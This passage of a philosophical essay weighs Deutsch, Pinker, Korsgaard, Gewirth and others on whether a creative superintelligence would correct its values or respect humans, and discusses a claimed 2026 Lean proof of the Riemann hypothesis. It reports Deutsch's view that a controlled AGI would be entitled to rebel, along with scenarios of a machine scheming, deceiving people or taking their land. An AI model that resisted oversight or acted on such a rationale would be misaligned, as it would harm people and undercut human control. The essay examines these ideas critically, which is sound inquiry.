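Deutsch could reply that no ant has ever explained anything, so we can't infer anything from the ants' failure about a species that invents new concepts when it needs them. Conitzer openly assumes a machine that is to us as we are to ants, which is the point in dispute. He also considers the alternative that reasoning can't get much better than ours. In that case, a superintelligence would understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study, or perhaps as well as several generations could by working together. People with a lot of help could then still contribute usefully to its decisions.

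Conitzer doubts that humans have passed such a threshold. He finds it implausible that humans, who appeared so recently, are already near the limit, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing significant lies beyond them. He mentions as possible evidence that people still have little intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century. Deutsch instead attributes slow progress in physics to an academic culture that became stultified from the 1920s onwards. Both explanations fit the same history, so quantum physics doesn't settle which is right.

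Perhaps we could understand a superintelligence's options once it had explained them, but would never have thought of them ourselves. Deutsch gives an example in his conversation with Pinker. In 1900, nobody would have mentioned the uranium atom if asked how the world would produce its electricity in 2000, yet a schoolchild can now learn how a reactor works. People who wanted to forbid a dangerous plan would need the concepts behind it before anyone had explained them.

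### Reading the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A case from November 2026 provides some numbers relevant to this disagreement. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude, and released it only in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct.

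Someone who spent five seconds on each of the proof's 17 million lines would need about eight years at eight hours a day, without a day off. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, which would take about thirteen days at the same pace.

The announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits Deutsch's view closely. People lacked the time and memory to follow the first version, but within five days it had been cut to less than half its length. The mathematician Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that, on a first look, the proof drew on the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry, both fields that humans built. An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026),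 soon summarised the argument in three sentences and mapped it as fourteen components. So far, the proof seems hard for people because it is long and unfamiliar, not because it contains an idea they can't understand.

But five seconds is only long enough to read a line, not to see why it is there. Dozens of people compiled the proof on their computers, and checking programs accepted it, before anyone could properly explain how it worked, so executing the proof didn't require understanding it. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide still reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. Torres reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. If a superintelligence produced a proof like this every day, mathematicians would fall further and further behind, even if they could eventually understand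 any one of the proofs.

AI also helped people catch up. Claude worked on the shorter proof, and Rubinstein wrote the guide with three AI systems. Unlike pencils, these systems can mislead their users or refuse to help, though Deutsch would presumably see them as better pencils. If we can understand a superintelligence only with its help, our understanding depends on how it already regards us.

The case doesn't really test Conitzer's worry, though. Claude learned its mathematics largely from human writing, so its concepts were likely to be close to ours. A machine that had developed its own mathematics might be much harder to follow.

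### Are today's models universal explainers?

In *The Deutsch Files I*, Deutsch said that ChatGPT had no understanding and showed no creativity. He added that "if they prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong," but he didn't expect that to happen.

He might now point out that Claude had a collaborator, Alpöge, who chose the problem and guided the work for months. But Claude supplied some of the central ideas, including the suggestion to chain together about √x theta lifts, which are constructions that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Other results have needed much less guidance. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. In September the company had announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes the mathematician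 Tristan Buckmaster, who called it a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment".

That comparison might help Deutsch's case, since hardly anyone thinks Deep Blue understood chess when it beat Garry Kasparov. He also argues that real creativity means stepping outside a formal system, and a Lean proof stays inside one. But another of his own arguments is a good reply. *On the Origin of Species* exists somewhere among all possible hundred-page books, he says, but Darwin didn't find it by searching them all, and nobody could. The same is true of the Riemann proof among all possible Lean files, so whatever Claude did to help find it wasn't blind search. By Deutsch's own standard, he was wrong about what these systems could do, and it is reasonable to say that they create mathematical knowledge.

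It is harder to say whether they are universal explainers. The Decoder reports that in September 2025 Deutsch accepted a more demanding test from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in which a future model would have to solve quantum gravity and explain why it picked that problem and how it solved it. The Riemann proof doesn't pass that kind of test, because Alpöge picked the problem. But choosing a problem is a different ability from solving one, and a mathematician who works only on problems assigned by a supervisor can still be creative.

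Present models are also uneven. Clark, in *Import AI 476* (2026), describes a test of visual reasoning with questions such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. People scored 93.1 per cent and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6. Deutsch can't easily conclude from this that the model isn't a general reasoner. He thinks that people who can't total a deposit slip are universal explainers who lack some software, and a defender of the model could say the same of its failures on this test. Deutsch also believes that creativity is impossible to define, so he offers no definition that would settle the matter. This is a problem for the threshold premise, since a superintelligence that wanted to know whether humans were above the threshold would have to judge by what we have explained, without knowing how much would be enough.

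If it judged in our favour, it would know that we can think about anything it can think about, but that alone wouldn't show that it shares our values. Deutsch told Patel that humans and artificial minds would have in common, among other things, science, art, falling in love, and being good and evil. So the machine and the people in the valley could follow each other's reasons perfectly, and the machine could still want the valley for its water. Deutsch argues separately that creative minds can correct what they want.

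## Deutsch's argument that creative minds can correct their values

Deutsch believes that any mind able to create new explanations must also be able to change what it wants. He explained parts of this view to the writer Sam Harris in Harris's *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), developed it in his essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), and defended it against the psychologist Steven Pinker in the dialogue that Walker hosted in 2023. Across these sources, his argument has five steps.

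1. Solving an open-ended problem takes knowledge that nobody can specify in advance.
2. A mind that solves such problems has to choose between conflicting aims, so it needs values.
3. It must be able to change those values, or it will sooner or later get stuck.
4. Moral knowledge is objective, and it grows through guesswork and criticism, as scientific knowledge does.
5. An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would therefore be a person who could learn morality as humans do.

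Deutsch supports the first step with his uranium example. Designers in 1900 who built a machine to look for new sources of electricity would have had no reason to let it think about uranium, and without uranium it could never have invented nuclear power. He adds that winning the Second World War took pure mathematics and skill at crosswords. Any list of permitted ideas that designers draw up will eventually lack one the machine needs.

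The same machine would have had to decide whether to work on steam engines, electrochemistry or solar energy. Deutsch says it would need values to make that choice, and would reach a dead end if it could never change them. In the essay he writes that "Objectives are ideas like any others", which a mind creates and improves as it goes along. A chess program can only look for winning moves, but an AGI that had learned to win at chess could decide halfway through a game to play the most interesting move instead, or invent a new game.

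In the fourth step, Deutsch argues that moral knowledge is possible. Some people deny this because no experiment can test moral claims, but he told Harris that similar reasoning would rule out scientific knowledge, because scientists don't derive their theories from observation either. He believes that all thinking beings must create knowledge by guessing and criticising, so he calls them all people, whatever they are made of.

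### Pinker's question

Pinker accepted that a creative machine might need to be free in what it could think about, but not that it had to be free in what it wanted. Deutsch had said that AGIs would have rights, that making them do huge computations for us would be slavery, and that the only outcome he could see was a slave revolt. Pinker, citing Hume, replied that a system's goals are independent of its intelligence, and asked why a powerful computer would care whether it was a slave. He said the old claim that slaves were happy and had no particular desire for autonomy was false of human beings, but might be true of a machine with very different goals.

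"In that case, I wouldn't call it general," Deutsch replied. He said someone could build a powerful computer that does one thing or ten things, but a creative machine can't also be obedient. Pinker thought a machine could be creative about the problem people gave it without having any other ambitions. In his view, a machine that composed melodies or looked for cures wouldn't want to get up and walk around unless somebody had programmed it to explore.

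Deutsch answered with the uranium example. Pinker agreed that the machine might need unlimited freedom to learn, but asked, "why would it need no constraints on goals?" Deutsch said that goals are a matter of morality. Pinker replied that they aren't necessarily, since even a thermostat has a goal, in the sense that it works to reach a certain state. Deutsch called the thermostat a non-creative system and then brought up the choice between steam, electrochemistry and solar energy.

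Pinker's last objection was that if only a completely free machine could find better medicines, people who wanted them would have to let a humanoid robot run amok in the hope that it found some. Deutsch wasn't sure this would work better than constraining the machine, but he said open societies do neither. Since the Enlightenment, they have combined creativity with stability through what the philosopher Karl Popper called traditions of criticism, which let people challenge existing ideas without destroying their society.

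### What "general" means here

If "general" means "able to revise its own goals", Deutsch's first reply to Pinker is true by definition, and we can't infer from it which machines people could build. A machine with a fixed goal would not be general in this sense, but it might still be far better than us at engineering, persuasion and war. It could even be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. It could flood the homes of the people in the valley whether or not it counted as an AGI.

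Deutsch also predicts that a machine with fixed values will get stuck on problems that a freer mind could solve. If he's right, that is an important fact about minds, because a machine that keeps getting stuck is less likely to take over the world. But to support the prediction he needs a problem that a mind can't solve because of what it wants, and the uranium example only shows a mind failing because there is something it can't think about.

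Deutsch's comments to Patel about Brett Hall also make his reply to Pinker harder to defend. Hall counts as a universal explainer even though he will never want to learn Mandarin enough to do it. A superintelligence could likewise be able to understand any idea and to question its goal, yet never want to question it. Deutsch says that Hall might feel differently if his circumstances changed. The same might be true of the machine, but nobody should rely on that.

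### Steam, solar energy and final goals

The choice between steam engines and solar energy is a choice of means. An engineer who wants electricity can compare costs and outputs, and change her mind repeatedly, without asking whether electricity is worth having. The example therefore shows that a creative mind must revise its instrumental goals, which Bostrom accepts, but not that it must revise its final goals.

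Research offers better examples. An alchemist trying to turn lead into gold may become so interested in how metals react that he becomes a chemist and forgets about the gold. If he had pursued only ideas that seemed likely to produce gold, he wouldn't have learned much chemistry. But he could also have explored other ideas and still wanted gold. Companies keep wanting profits while they pay for basic research, which they fund without knowing what it will find because some of it proves profitable.

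Deutsch gave Harris a more radical reason to expect final goals to change. The paperclip story, he said, assumes that each of a mind's values rests on a deeper one, down to a value that nothing can change. He thinks no knowledge has that structure. People are born with desires and aversions and begin changing them immediately. Some, for example, choose celibacy. His favourite example is parachuting, which people learn to enjoy despite an inborn fear of heights because they know that the parachute will probably save them.

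Hume could easily explain the parachutist, who already liked excitement and has learned that the jump probably won't hurt her. Celibacy is harder to explain this way, but a monk usually gives up sex for something he values more. Even if humans can revise anything in their minds, evolution gave them a jumble of competing urges, and engineers might build a mind with more orderly motives. To rule out the paperclip maker, Deutsch would have to show that no mind could have values it was unable to revise. When Harris suggested that people might be stupid enough to build a paperclip maker anyway, Deutsch said that our culture has ways of preventing this but that "it could happen".

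Harris supported Deutsch's argument by pointing out that men don't spend all their time donating to sperm banks. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same example to distinguish knowing from caring. The example should worry an optimist, because if an AGI can move as far from its original values as people have from maximising their offspring, it can also lose whatever concern for humans it started with.

### Which way would the corrections go?

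Deutsch believes that some values are objectively better than others, so a mind that criticises its values can improve them. In a December 2020 Twitter exchange, quoted in the newsletter post *Highlights and commentary*, he wrote that a theory telling people to enslave others is false. Roko Mijic asked how an impartial alien that had never met another intelligent being could work this out. Deutsch suggested that it might begin by guessing how best to promote the creation of knowledge.

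He had given Harris a fuller version, arguing that if all our beliefs may be wrong, protecting the means of correcting them matters more than protecting any particular belief. He concluded that institutions that suppress the growth of moral knowledge are immoral, and that slavery is an abomination. This argument comes closer than anything else Deutsch says about morality to giving one general reasoner a reason to value another, since any mind that can criticise might find a mistake others have missed. A superintelligence that accepted it would have a reason to listen to the people in the valley.

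It might not be a strong reason. If the machine thinks a thousand times as fast as the residents and can run copies of itself to argue with, they may add very little to the growth of knowledge compared with computers cooled by their river. Deutsch could reply that nobody can know in advance whose criticism will matter. That would be a good reason not to kill or silence the residents, but the machine could move them somewhere worse and keep listening to them. Deutsch doesn't treat human welfare as the final standard. He told Harris that it is a good approximation in most practical situations, but that he could imagine circumstances in which it would be right for the whole human race to commit suicide.

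It is also unclear how a mind would notice that its values were wrong. An engineer with a false theory of bridges will eventually see one fall down. Deutsch thinks that societies which suppress criticism stagnate, and stagnation may be a similar sign that a society's values are wrong. But a society can encourage criticism among some of its members and treat the rest terribly. Ancient Athens kept slaves, yet Deutsch's essay gives it as an example of a place that made far more progress than its population would lead one to expect.

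### Creative people with terrible values

In February 2026 the podcaster Reuben Adams, who admires Deutsch's books but found his views on AI risk puzzling, interviewed him for about an hour and forty minutes. The interview, *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, has a ten-minute section titled "The orthogonality thesis and Hitler". Its listed topics include whether AGI and human values would converge, whether the starting values matter, and whether moral arguments always change our actions.

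We can predict very little about what a mind will do next year from its ability to correct its values. Hitler, for example, was human and so, on Deutsch's theory, a universal explainer. He could have understood the arguments against his beliefs, and as far as anyone knows he could have accepted them. He didn't, and neither did many of the educated people who worked for him.

Deutsch's own account of history provides a much larger example. If it is right, minds able to correct their values have mostly failed to do so. He argues in the essay that our ancestors could think creatively for hundreds of thousands of years, and that in nearly all of that time almost nothing improved. They used this creativity to pass on old customs exactly, and trained children so harshly that as adults they could hardly imagine doing anything new. He says they had fully human potential but were "monstrously inhuman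 in the actual content of their thoughts". He told Harris that several societies later tried to establish traditions of criticism, and that every attempt failed except the European Enlightenment.

Deutsch draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. He argues that the more narrowly a mind is fixed on one aim, the worse it becomes at overcoming difficulties it didn't foresee, which is why the static societies never transformed the planet. He is probably partly right, but a fanatic who is weaker than he might have been can still be strong. Nazi Germany conquered much of Europe before it lost. A superintelligence could lose much of its ability and still be able to defeat the people in the valley. It might not lose much anyway, because prehistoric people were afraid of new ideas in general, whereas a superintelligence that only wanted to make paperclips would welcome any new idea that led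 to more of them.

A superintelligence could correct its values faster than we do. Europeans went on trading slaves for much of the Enlightenment, and it took generations of argument to end the trade. A machine thinking a thousand times as fast as we do could get through a century of moral argument in about five weeks. This is a reason for hope if the machine wants to have the argument, and if it waits for the result before doing something that would harm us irreversibly.

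### Raising an AGI

Deutsch doesn't claim that creativity makes minds good. When Harris asked him whether some deep principle of computation or knowledge would prevent us from building a nightmare, he said no, and denied that there is "some magical force for good". In his view, we can learn from the universality of computation what must be so, but living safely with AGIs is "available to us if we play our cards right". He found it plausible that we will keep civilisation stable, with or without AI, and also plausible that we won't.

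Deutsch thinks a good outcome would depend on treating an AGI much as good parents treat a child. It would start with our culture, since we have no other to give it. He wants it to have full human rights and a place in society, and told Pinker that creating an AGI without giving it the means to join us as a person would be a crime against the AGI and against humanity. People would also need to adjust their laws, including those on education, so that AGIs did not grow up to be enemies of civilisation. He concedes that this kind of upbringing isn't foolproof, but thinks we are very good at it, since at most one child in 100 million or so becomes a serious danger to society.

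With about eight billion people, that rate would give us roughly eighty such people. The rest of us can usually contain them because none of them is much stronger or cleverer than everybody else. A superintelligence would be much cleverer than us, so we couldn't count on containing it. The rate also describes children who grow up separately, with different parents and friends. If a company raised one AGI badly and then ran a million copies of it, every copy would have had the same bad upbringing.

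Harris worried that a machine thinking a million times as fast as its parents could do 20,000 years of scheming in a week. Deutsch answered that it would first have to get one year ahead of us, and at that point it would want to take us along. He thought we could adopt its new ideas if they were better than ours and talk it out of them if they weren't. This seems right for an AGI that begins by caring about us and drifts away slowly. It is less reassuring if the first year passes in half a minute, as it would at that speed. Deutsch expects technology that speeds up our own thinking to arrive before such a machine does. When Harris asked what would happen if it didn't, Deutsch called the scenario "a bit implausible" and compared the machine to our descendants in 20,000 years, whose values may also strike us as horrible.

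Some of Deutsch's admirers see a sharp difference between raising an AGI and "aligning" it, which means designing or training it to have the values its makers want. A reader of Häggström's blog argued that it is wrong to deny any general intelligence freedom of choice and thought. Häggström asked whether the reader also opposed raising children to behave well. He thought that you would need a satisfactory theory of free will to call a well-raised child free and an aligned AGI unfree, and that philosophers don't have one. Deutsch's essay suggests a simpler test, which is that a free mind must be able to consider any idea, including that its teachers were wrong. But an AGI raised to pass that test might decide that its teachers were wrong about the value of human life.

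Deutsch expects the worst results from people who try to avoid this risk by keeping AGIs under control. He writes that an AGI built so that it couldn't help playing chess would be like a brainwashed child, and would be morally entitled to rebel. He told Pinker that a slave revolt is the most plausible way for AGI to end in disaster. He doesn't share the hope that any sufficiently intelligent machine will be kind to us, because he thinks the way its makers treat it matters more than almost anything else.

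Developers train models partly by rewarding them for good answers, and Deutsch writes that a stream of externally imposed rewards and punishments would be "poison" to an AGI. He doesn't think this training harms present systems, because he doesn't think they are people, and he says developers will have to drop it to build a system that is a person. He expects that we'll know an AGI when we see one, though he calls this ability only partial. If this training does produce an AGI and its developers fail to recognise it, they could spend years treating a person in a way he believes leads to revolt.

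## Kant and Korsgaard: does valuing anything commit a reasoner to valuing all reasoners?

Deutsch expects an AGI to treat us well if we bring it up well. Kant offers hope of something more dependable, because he thought morality binds every being that can reason, whatever it is made of and whoever raised it. He wrote in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (an older English title for the *Groundwork*) that everything in nature works according to laws, but only rational beings can act on their idea of a law. A stone falls without any idea of the law of gravity, whereas a person can keep a promise because she believes in keeping promises.

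According to Kant's formula of humanity, the moral law requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. A superintelligence could therefore use the people in the valley as a means, by paying them to service its turbines, as long as it also respected them as people with aims of their own. If it flooded their homes for convenience, it would be ignoring those aims altogether.

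Kant uses "humanity" to mean the capacity to set ends by reason, or to decide what is worth pursuing, rather than the human species. A machine could in principle have this capacity. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004), he considers humanity an end in itself because of its potential for freedom. Some Kantians use the word more strictly. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, uses it for the rational capacity to act out of respect for the moral law. A machine might be able to set ends without having such respect.

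In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered what Kant's view would imply if machines began designing ever more intelligent successors. If more intelligent beings are also more rational, each generation should be more moral than the last. But it would also be harder for us to choose the machines' values, because they might reject ours as irrational. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but wasn't certain. He also noted that Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that includes morality, which an extremely intelligent machine could lack.

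### Korsgaard's argument

To answer this worry, a Kantian needs to start from a kind of thinking that doesn't already include morality. Korsgaard's four-step argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1992) starts from the ability to think about one's own thoughts and desires.

1. A mind that can reflect on its desires needs reasons before it can act on them.
2. When it treats a desire as a reason, it relies on its own authority to choose ends, so it must value itself as a chooser of ends.
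3. Reasons are public, so one agent's reasons can be reasons for another.
4. It must therefore value the capacity to choose ends in everyone who has it.

Korsgaard thinks a lower animal simply acts on its desires, because its attention is fixed on the world. A person who wants something can step back and ask whether wanting it is a reason to act. If she still endorses the desire after reflecting on it, she has a reason; otherwise she needs a different one.

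To answer the question, she needs some idea of who she is. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity, a description under which you value yourself and find your life worth living, such as being somebody's friend or belonging to a religion. A psychiatrist keeps her patients' secrets because that is part of being a psychiatrist. Nobody has to be a psychiatrist, but a reflective being needs some practical identity, or it would have no reasons and couldn't act. Korsgaard thinks that once you see this, you have to accept that it matters what beings like you do, because you can't go on acting for reasons while denying that their source has any value. She is updating Kant's argument that we take things to be important because they are important to us, and so must take ourselves to be important.

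### Does a machine need reasons?

Suppose a superintelligence has one fixed final goal of making paperclips. It might be like Korsgaard's lower animal, only far cleverer. It would compare thousands of ways to make paperclips and choose the best without asking whether wanting paperclips was a reason to make them.

In an essay for Oxford University Press, the philosopher Tim Mulgan writes that if Kant is right that rational agents' values converge, this applies only to agents with conscious goals, plans and values. A "myopic machine" could lack all of these and still be superbly efficient at manipulating the world to bring about particular outcomes. Wright thinks that programmers can make a machine do what is right, but can't make it freely choose to do it because it is right. Korsgaard (2010), in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, calls the ability to be moved by the thought that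 you ought to do something "normative self-government", and believes that non-rational animals lack it. It isn't obvious that all machines must lack it too, since genes and upbringing shape a human brain much as programming and training shape a machine, but a machine could be powerful without it.

A Kantian could reply that a superintelligence would have to reflect, because it would have to do science. In her lectures, Korsgaard discusses alien scientists, who must have asked themselves what they ought to believe. She concludes that they would share our most general ideas of the good and the right, even if they had different views about what was good or right, and that there would be "a kind of convergence" between us. A superintelligence would also have to ask whether its evidence was good enough, so it would need at least some of the reflection that Korsgaard describes. But it could ask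 whether a measurement was a reason to believe that a dam would hold without ever asking whether making paperclips was a reason to build the dam. In people, one capacity seems to produce both questions. But Korsgaard is writing about the human mind, and she gives no argument that engineers couldn't build a mind that asked only about its beliefs.

### The shmagent

The philosopher David Enoch accepts for the sake of argument that being an agent commits you to certain standards, and asks why anyone should care about being an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", which is as much like an agent as possible but lacks whatever Korsgaard thinks an agent must have. If you tell a shmagent that its movements don't count as actions, it can answer that it is happy with movements. Someone who pushes chess pieces around without trying to win may not be playing chess, but that gives him no reason to start playing.

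Defenders of Korsgaard's approach reply that you can't leave agency as you can a game of chess, because anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already acting as one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), Enoch answers that even if we can't escape an activity, it doesn't follow that its standards give us reasons. Silverstein argues in *The Shmagency Question* (2015) that philosophers have considerably overestimated the objection, because both sides have mistaken where the authority of agency's standards comes from. Paakkunainen argues in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. This seems plausible, since a father has reasons to feed his children whether or not he had any reason to become a father.

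These are decent replies to a philosopher who asks why she should be an agent. They don't help the people in the valley much, because Mulgan's myopic machine would be a shmagent that could flood their homes without engaging in the debate. If Korsgaard were right about agency, the machine wouldn't really be acting, but the homes would still be flooded.

There is also a problem with using Korsgaard's theory to make predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics including the philosopher G. A. Cohen have asked how an agent could break a rule it must follow to count as an agent. Korsgaard replies that an agent must be trying to follow the principles of practical reason, but may do so badly. Without this reply, her theory couldn't account for people who act badly, but the reply also allows for a superintelligence that acts badly.

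### Must it value itself?

Even if the machine asks whether it has a reason to make paperclips, by Korsgaard's own account it could settle on a law of its own without arriving at morality. She distinguishes Kant's categorical imperative, which she takes to require only that we act on principles we could will as laws, from the moral law, which requires principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together in a workable system of cooperation. An agent might make it a law to follow whatever desire it had at the moment, or to serve its own interests over its whole life. "Always do whatever makes the most paperclips" also seems to qualify as a law in this sense.

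Cohen's example of someone with such a law is a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. He can reflect on the code, identify with it and feel bound by it to do something hideous. Korsgaard replied that if the Mafioso asked why his code mattered, he would find that it depended on the value of his own humanity, which committed him to valuing humanity in general. She concluded that he would then have to give up being a Mafioso.

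Korsgaard's reply assumes that things matter because somebody values them, but the machine might think that paperclips matter in themselves and that it is merely good at making them. It would then treat its own agency merely as a means, protecting itself for as long as it was useful and melting itself down for wire if that would make a few more paperclips. Korsgaard would say that it misunderstood where value comes from. She may be right, but the machine could still be excellent at making paperclips despite that mistake.

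Even a machine that agreed with Korsgaard about where value comes from might not value itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection that something can be a condition of value without being valuable. For instance, a joke may be funny only because people laugh at it, but that doesn't make the people funny. Korsgaard responds by relying on principles that are part of reasoning itself, so that an agent commits itself to them simply by choosing. This again raises the question of whether the machine has to reason that way.

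The philosopher Sharon Street thinks that no amount of reasoning would lead every agent to morality. Like Korsgaard, she denies that values exist independently of those who value things, but she thinks that an agent's reasons depend on the values it happens to start with. She imagines an ideally coherent Caligula whose only aim is to make people suffer as much as possible. He has thought everything through and makes no mistakes about the facts. Street concludes that, given his values, he has reasons to torture people, though the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him.

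Kantians disagree about Caligula, the Roman emperor who used his power to hurt people. Korsgaard thinks he is mistaken by his own standards, though he may never realise it because he reflects badly or doesn't know enough. If so, a superintelligence would be more likely than Caligula to notice the mistake. But Korsgaard needs to identify a contradiction in his values, and it is hard to find one. He can value his own power to choose because he uses it to hurt people, and see other people's power to choose as something to crush.

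Stephen Engstrom, another Kantian, allows that we can conceive of a coherent Caligula, but argues that general facts about moral feeling, people's dependence on one another and their need to coordinate rule him out. Onora O'Neill also bases her Kantian argument on the needs of limited, vulnerable beings. She argues that because we have to reason together and nothing coordinates us in advance, we should act only on principles that others could follow too, which excludes coercing and deceiving them. These arguments are more believable about people than the claim that Caligula contradicts himself, but they apply less well to a superintelligence, which might be much less vulnerable than we are and able to coordinate with copies of itself.

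Street has since looked for a more universal ethics. She suggests that every agent faces the problem of becoming attached to things and losing them, and that the best solution may be to identify with a point of view that belongs to no one in particular, from which compassion follows. A superintelligence might find this persuasive, but it would not need the solution if it responded to losing a billion paperclips just by replacing them.

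### Are our reasons also its reasons?

Even if the machine did value its own agency for its own sake, it might not value ours. Bernard Williams raised this objection to a similar argument of Gewirth's, and Korsgaard accepts it. To be consistent, I may have to admit that your agency matters to you just as mine matters to me, but yours still need not matter to me. Similarly, two chess players can both want to win without either being inconsistent. Korsgaard adds that an argument from consistency would in any case lead to the wrong kind of duty, because I would owe it to myself rather than to you to treat you well.

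Korsgaard therefore argues that reasons are public, modeling her argument on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against private languages. If you name a sensation "S" and can't describe it in any other way, you will be right whenever you feel like calling something "S". But a word that you can never use wrongly doesn't mean anything. You can invent your own language, but you must be able in principle to teach it to someone else. Korsgaard thinks that reasons work in the same way. To call something a reason is to say that someone should act on it, and you must be able to bind another person to a reason in whatever way you bind yourself.

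The comparison seems to show less than she needs. It may show that others must be able to understand my reasons, but not that they must share them. A codebreaker who reads an enemy's order to attack understands it but feels no obligation to obey it. Similarly, the residents of the valley can understand why a machine that wants paperclips would want their river, but this gives them no reason to hand it over. The machine could also understand why they want to stay and not be moved by it.

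Korsgaard would probably say that nobody was speaking to the codebreaker. She points out that if I call your name and you keep walking, you are ignoring me, and you will probably feel that you owe me an excuse. When a student and a teacher look for a time to meet, they treat the student's wish to talk and the teacher's need to get home as considerations that count for both of them, rather than each calculating privately and announcing the result. She thinks people usually reason together this way, and that we need a special reason to ignore other people's reasons but not to listen to them.

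This describes people well, but someone who cares only about his own reasons can say that it is only psychology, and that humans happen to be easily swayed by one another. Korsgaard answers him with an argument from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Suppose you are tormenting a stranger who asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" You realise that you would resent it, not just dislike it, because you would think your tormentor had an obligation to stop. If you have a claim on others just because you are a person, the stranger has the same claim on you.

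If the residents put this question to a machine that wanted only paperclips, it could honestly answer that it wouldn't like it. If someone flooded its factory, it would make fewer paperclips, so it would try to prevent the flood. But it needn't resent the people responsible, because it needn't think they owed it anything. It would regard them much as we regard bad weather. Nagel's argument doesn't apply to this machine, because it requires a being that makes claims on others.

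Korsgaard's argument depends mostly on her claim that reasons are public, meaning that one agent's reasons have force for other agents too. Without that claim, a machine could accept everything she says about the value of its own agency and still treat humans as an obstacle. A powerful optimiser doesn't have to accept that reasons are public, because it can predict people, bargain with them and deceive them by knowing what their reasons are, without treating any of those reasons as its own.

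A Kantian could respond by defining agency as social. Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, argues that the usual Kantian conception of agency is too individualistic to explain why morality is social, and proposes a social one. If being an agent means giving reasons to others and taking reasons from them, it is much easier to show that every agent must take our reasons seriously. But a machine that pursued only paperclips might then not be an agent, and the shmagent objection would apply again.

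Korsgaard's argument has more force against the kind of AGI that Deutsch describes, which would rebel because we had enslaved it. If a machine complained that we had wronged it, we could ask it whether anyone who can choose their own ends has a claim to freedom, or only machines. If it said anyone, it would have to respect the people in the valley. If it said only machines, it would owe us an explanation of what makes machines special. It could refuse to give one, but it would then have a harder time explaining why we should listen to its complaint.

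Even a machine that accepted the whole argument might flood the valley. Korsgaard says that reflection has authority over us but not "irresistible power", and people often fail to do what they decide they ought to do. She also leaves open how to settle conflicts between moral obligations and those that come from our other identities, and says that the moral ones need not always win. A superintelligence that saw itself both as one reasoner among others and as the guardian of a great scientific project could recognise what it owed the residents and still decide that the project's need for the water came first.

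## Gewirth: must every agent grant rights to other agents?

Korsgaard's argument depends on the machine asking whether its desires are reasons and accepting that reasons are public. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to avoid both assumptions. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must, to be consistent, grant rights to everyone else who does. If he was right, this requirement applies to any superintelligence that chooses a goal and acts on it.

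Gewirth called his method "dialectically necessary". Each step has to be something that an agent must accept, from its own point of view, because denying it would contradict its being an agent. He therefore couldn't assume that suffering is bad, for example, because an agent might not care. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains that the argument shows only that every rational agent must hold that agents have rights, not that they actually have them. That would be enough for the people in the valley, who want to know what the machine would accept.

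The argument has six steps.

1. I act for a purpose that I regard as good.
2. Freedom and well-being are necessary for any action.
3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So I must claim a right to them.
5. The ground of my claim is that I am an agent with purposes.
6. So I must grant the same right to every agent.

"Good" here means only worth achieving by the agent's own standards, so a burglar regards burglary as good. Freedom means controlling your behaviour through your own informed and unforced choices. Well-being includes what you need to act at all, such as life, health and shelter. It also includes what you need to keep or improve your ability to act, such as education and safety from theft.

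Gewirth calls the right in step 4 "prudential" because the agent claims it for the sake of its own purposes. It becomes a moral right only in step 6, when the agent has to take other agents' interests into account. The result is his principle of generic consistency, which requires every agent to respect "the generic rights of your recipients as well as of yourself". Recipients are those an action affects, and generic rights are rights to freedom and well-being.

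### A farmer and a superintelligence

Suppose a farmer wants to plant an orchard. She couldn't plant it, or do much else, if someone locked her up or took away her food and her house. So she has to regard her freedom and well-being as necessary, and she claims a right to them. She must base this claim on having purposes she wants to achieve, because she would need freedom and well-being just as much if she opened a bar instead of growing apples. Her neighbour has purposes too, so she must grant him the same right.

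Now suppose a superintelligence wants to fill the Earth with computers. It needs control over its own behaviour, electricity, working hardware and accurate information. It would need these whatever its goal, so it must regard them as necessary goods and claim that nobody may switch it off or tamper with it. It makes this claim because it is an agent with purposes. The farmer is one too, so the machine must not drown her or take her house. It must also give up its plan, because covering the whole planet with computers would leave people nowhere to live.

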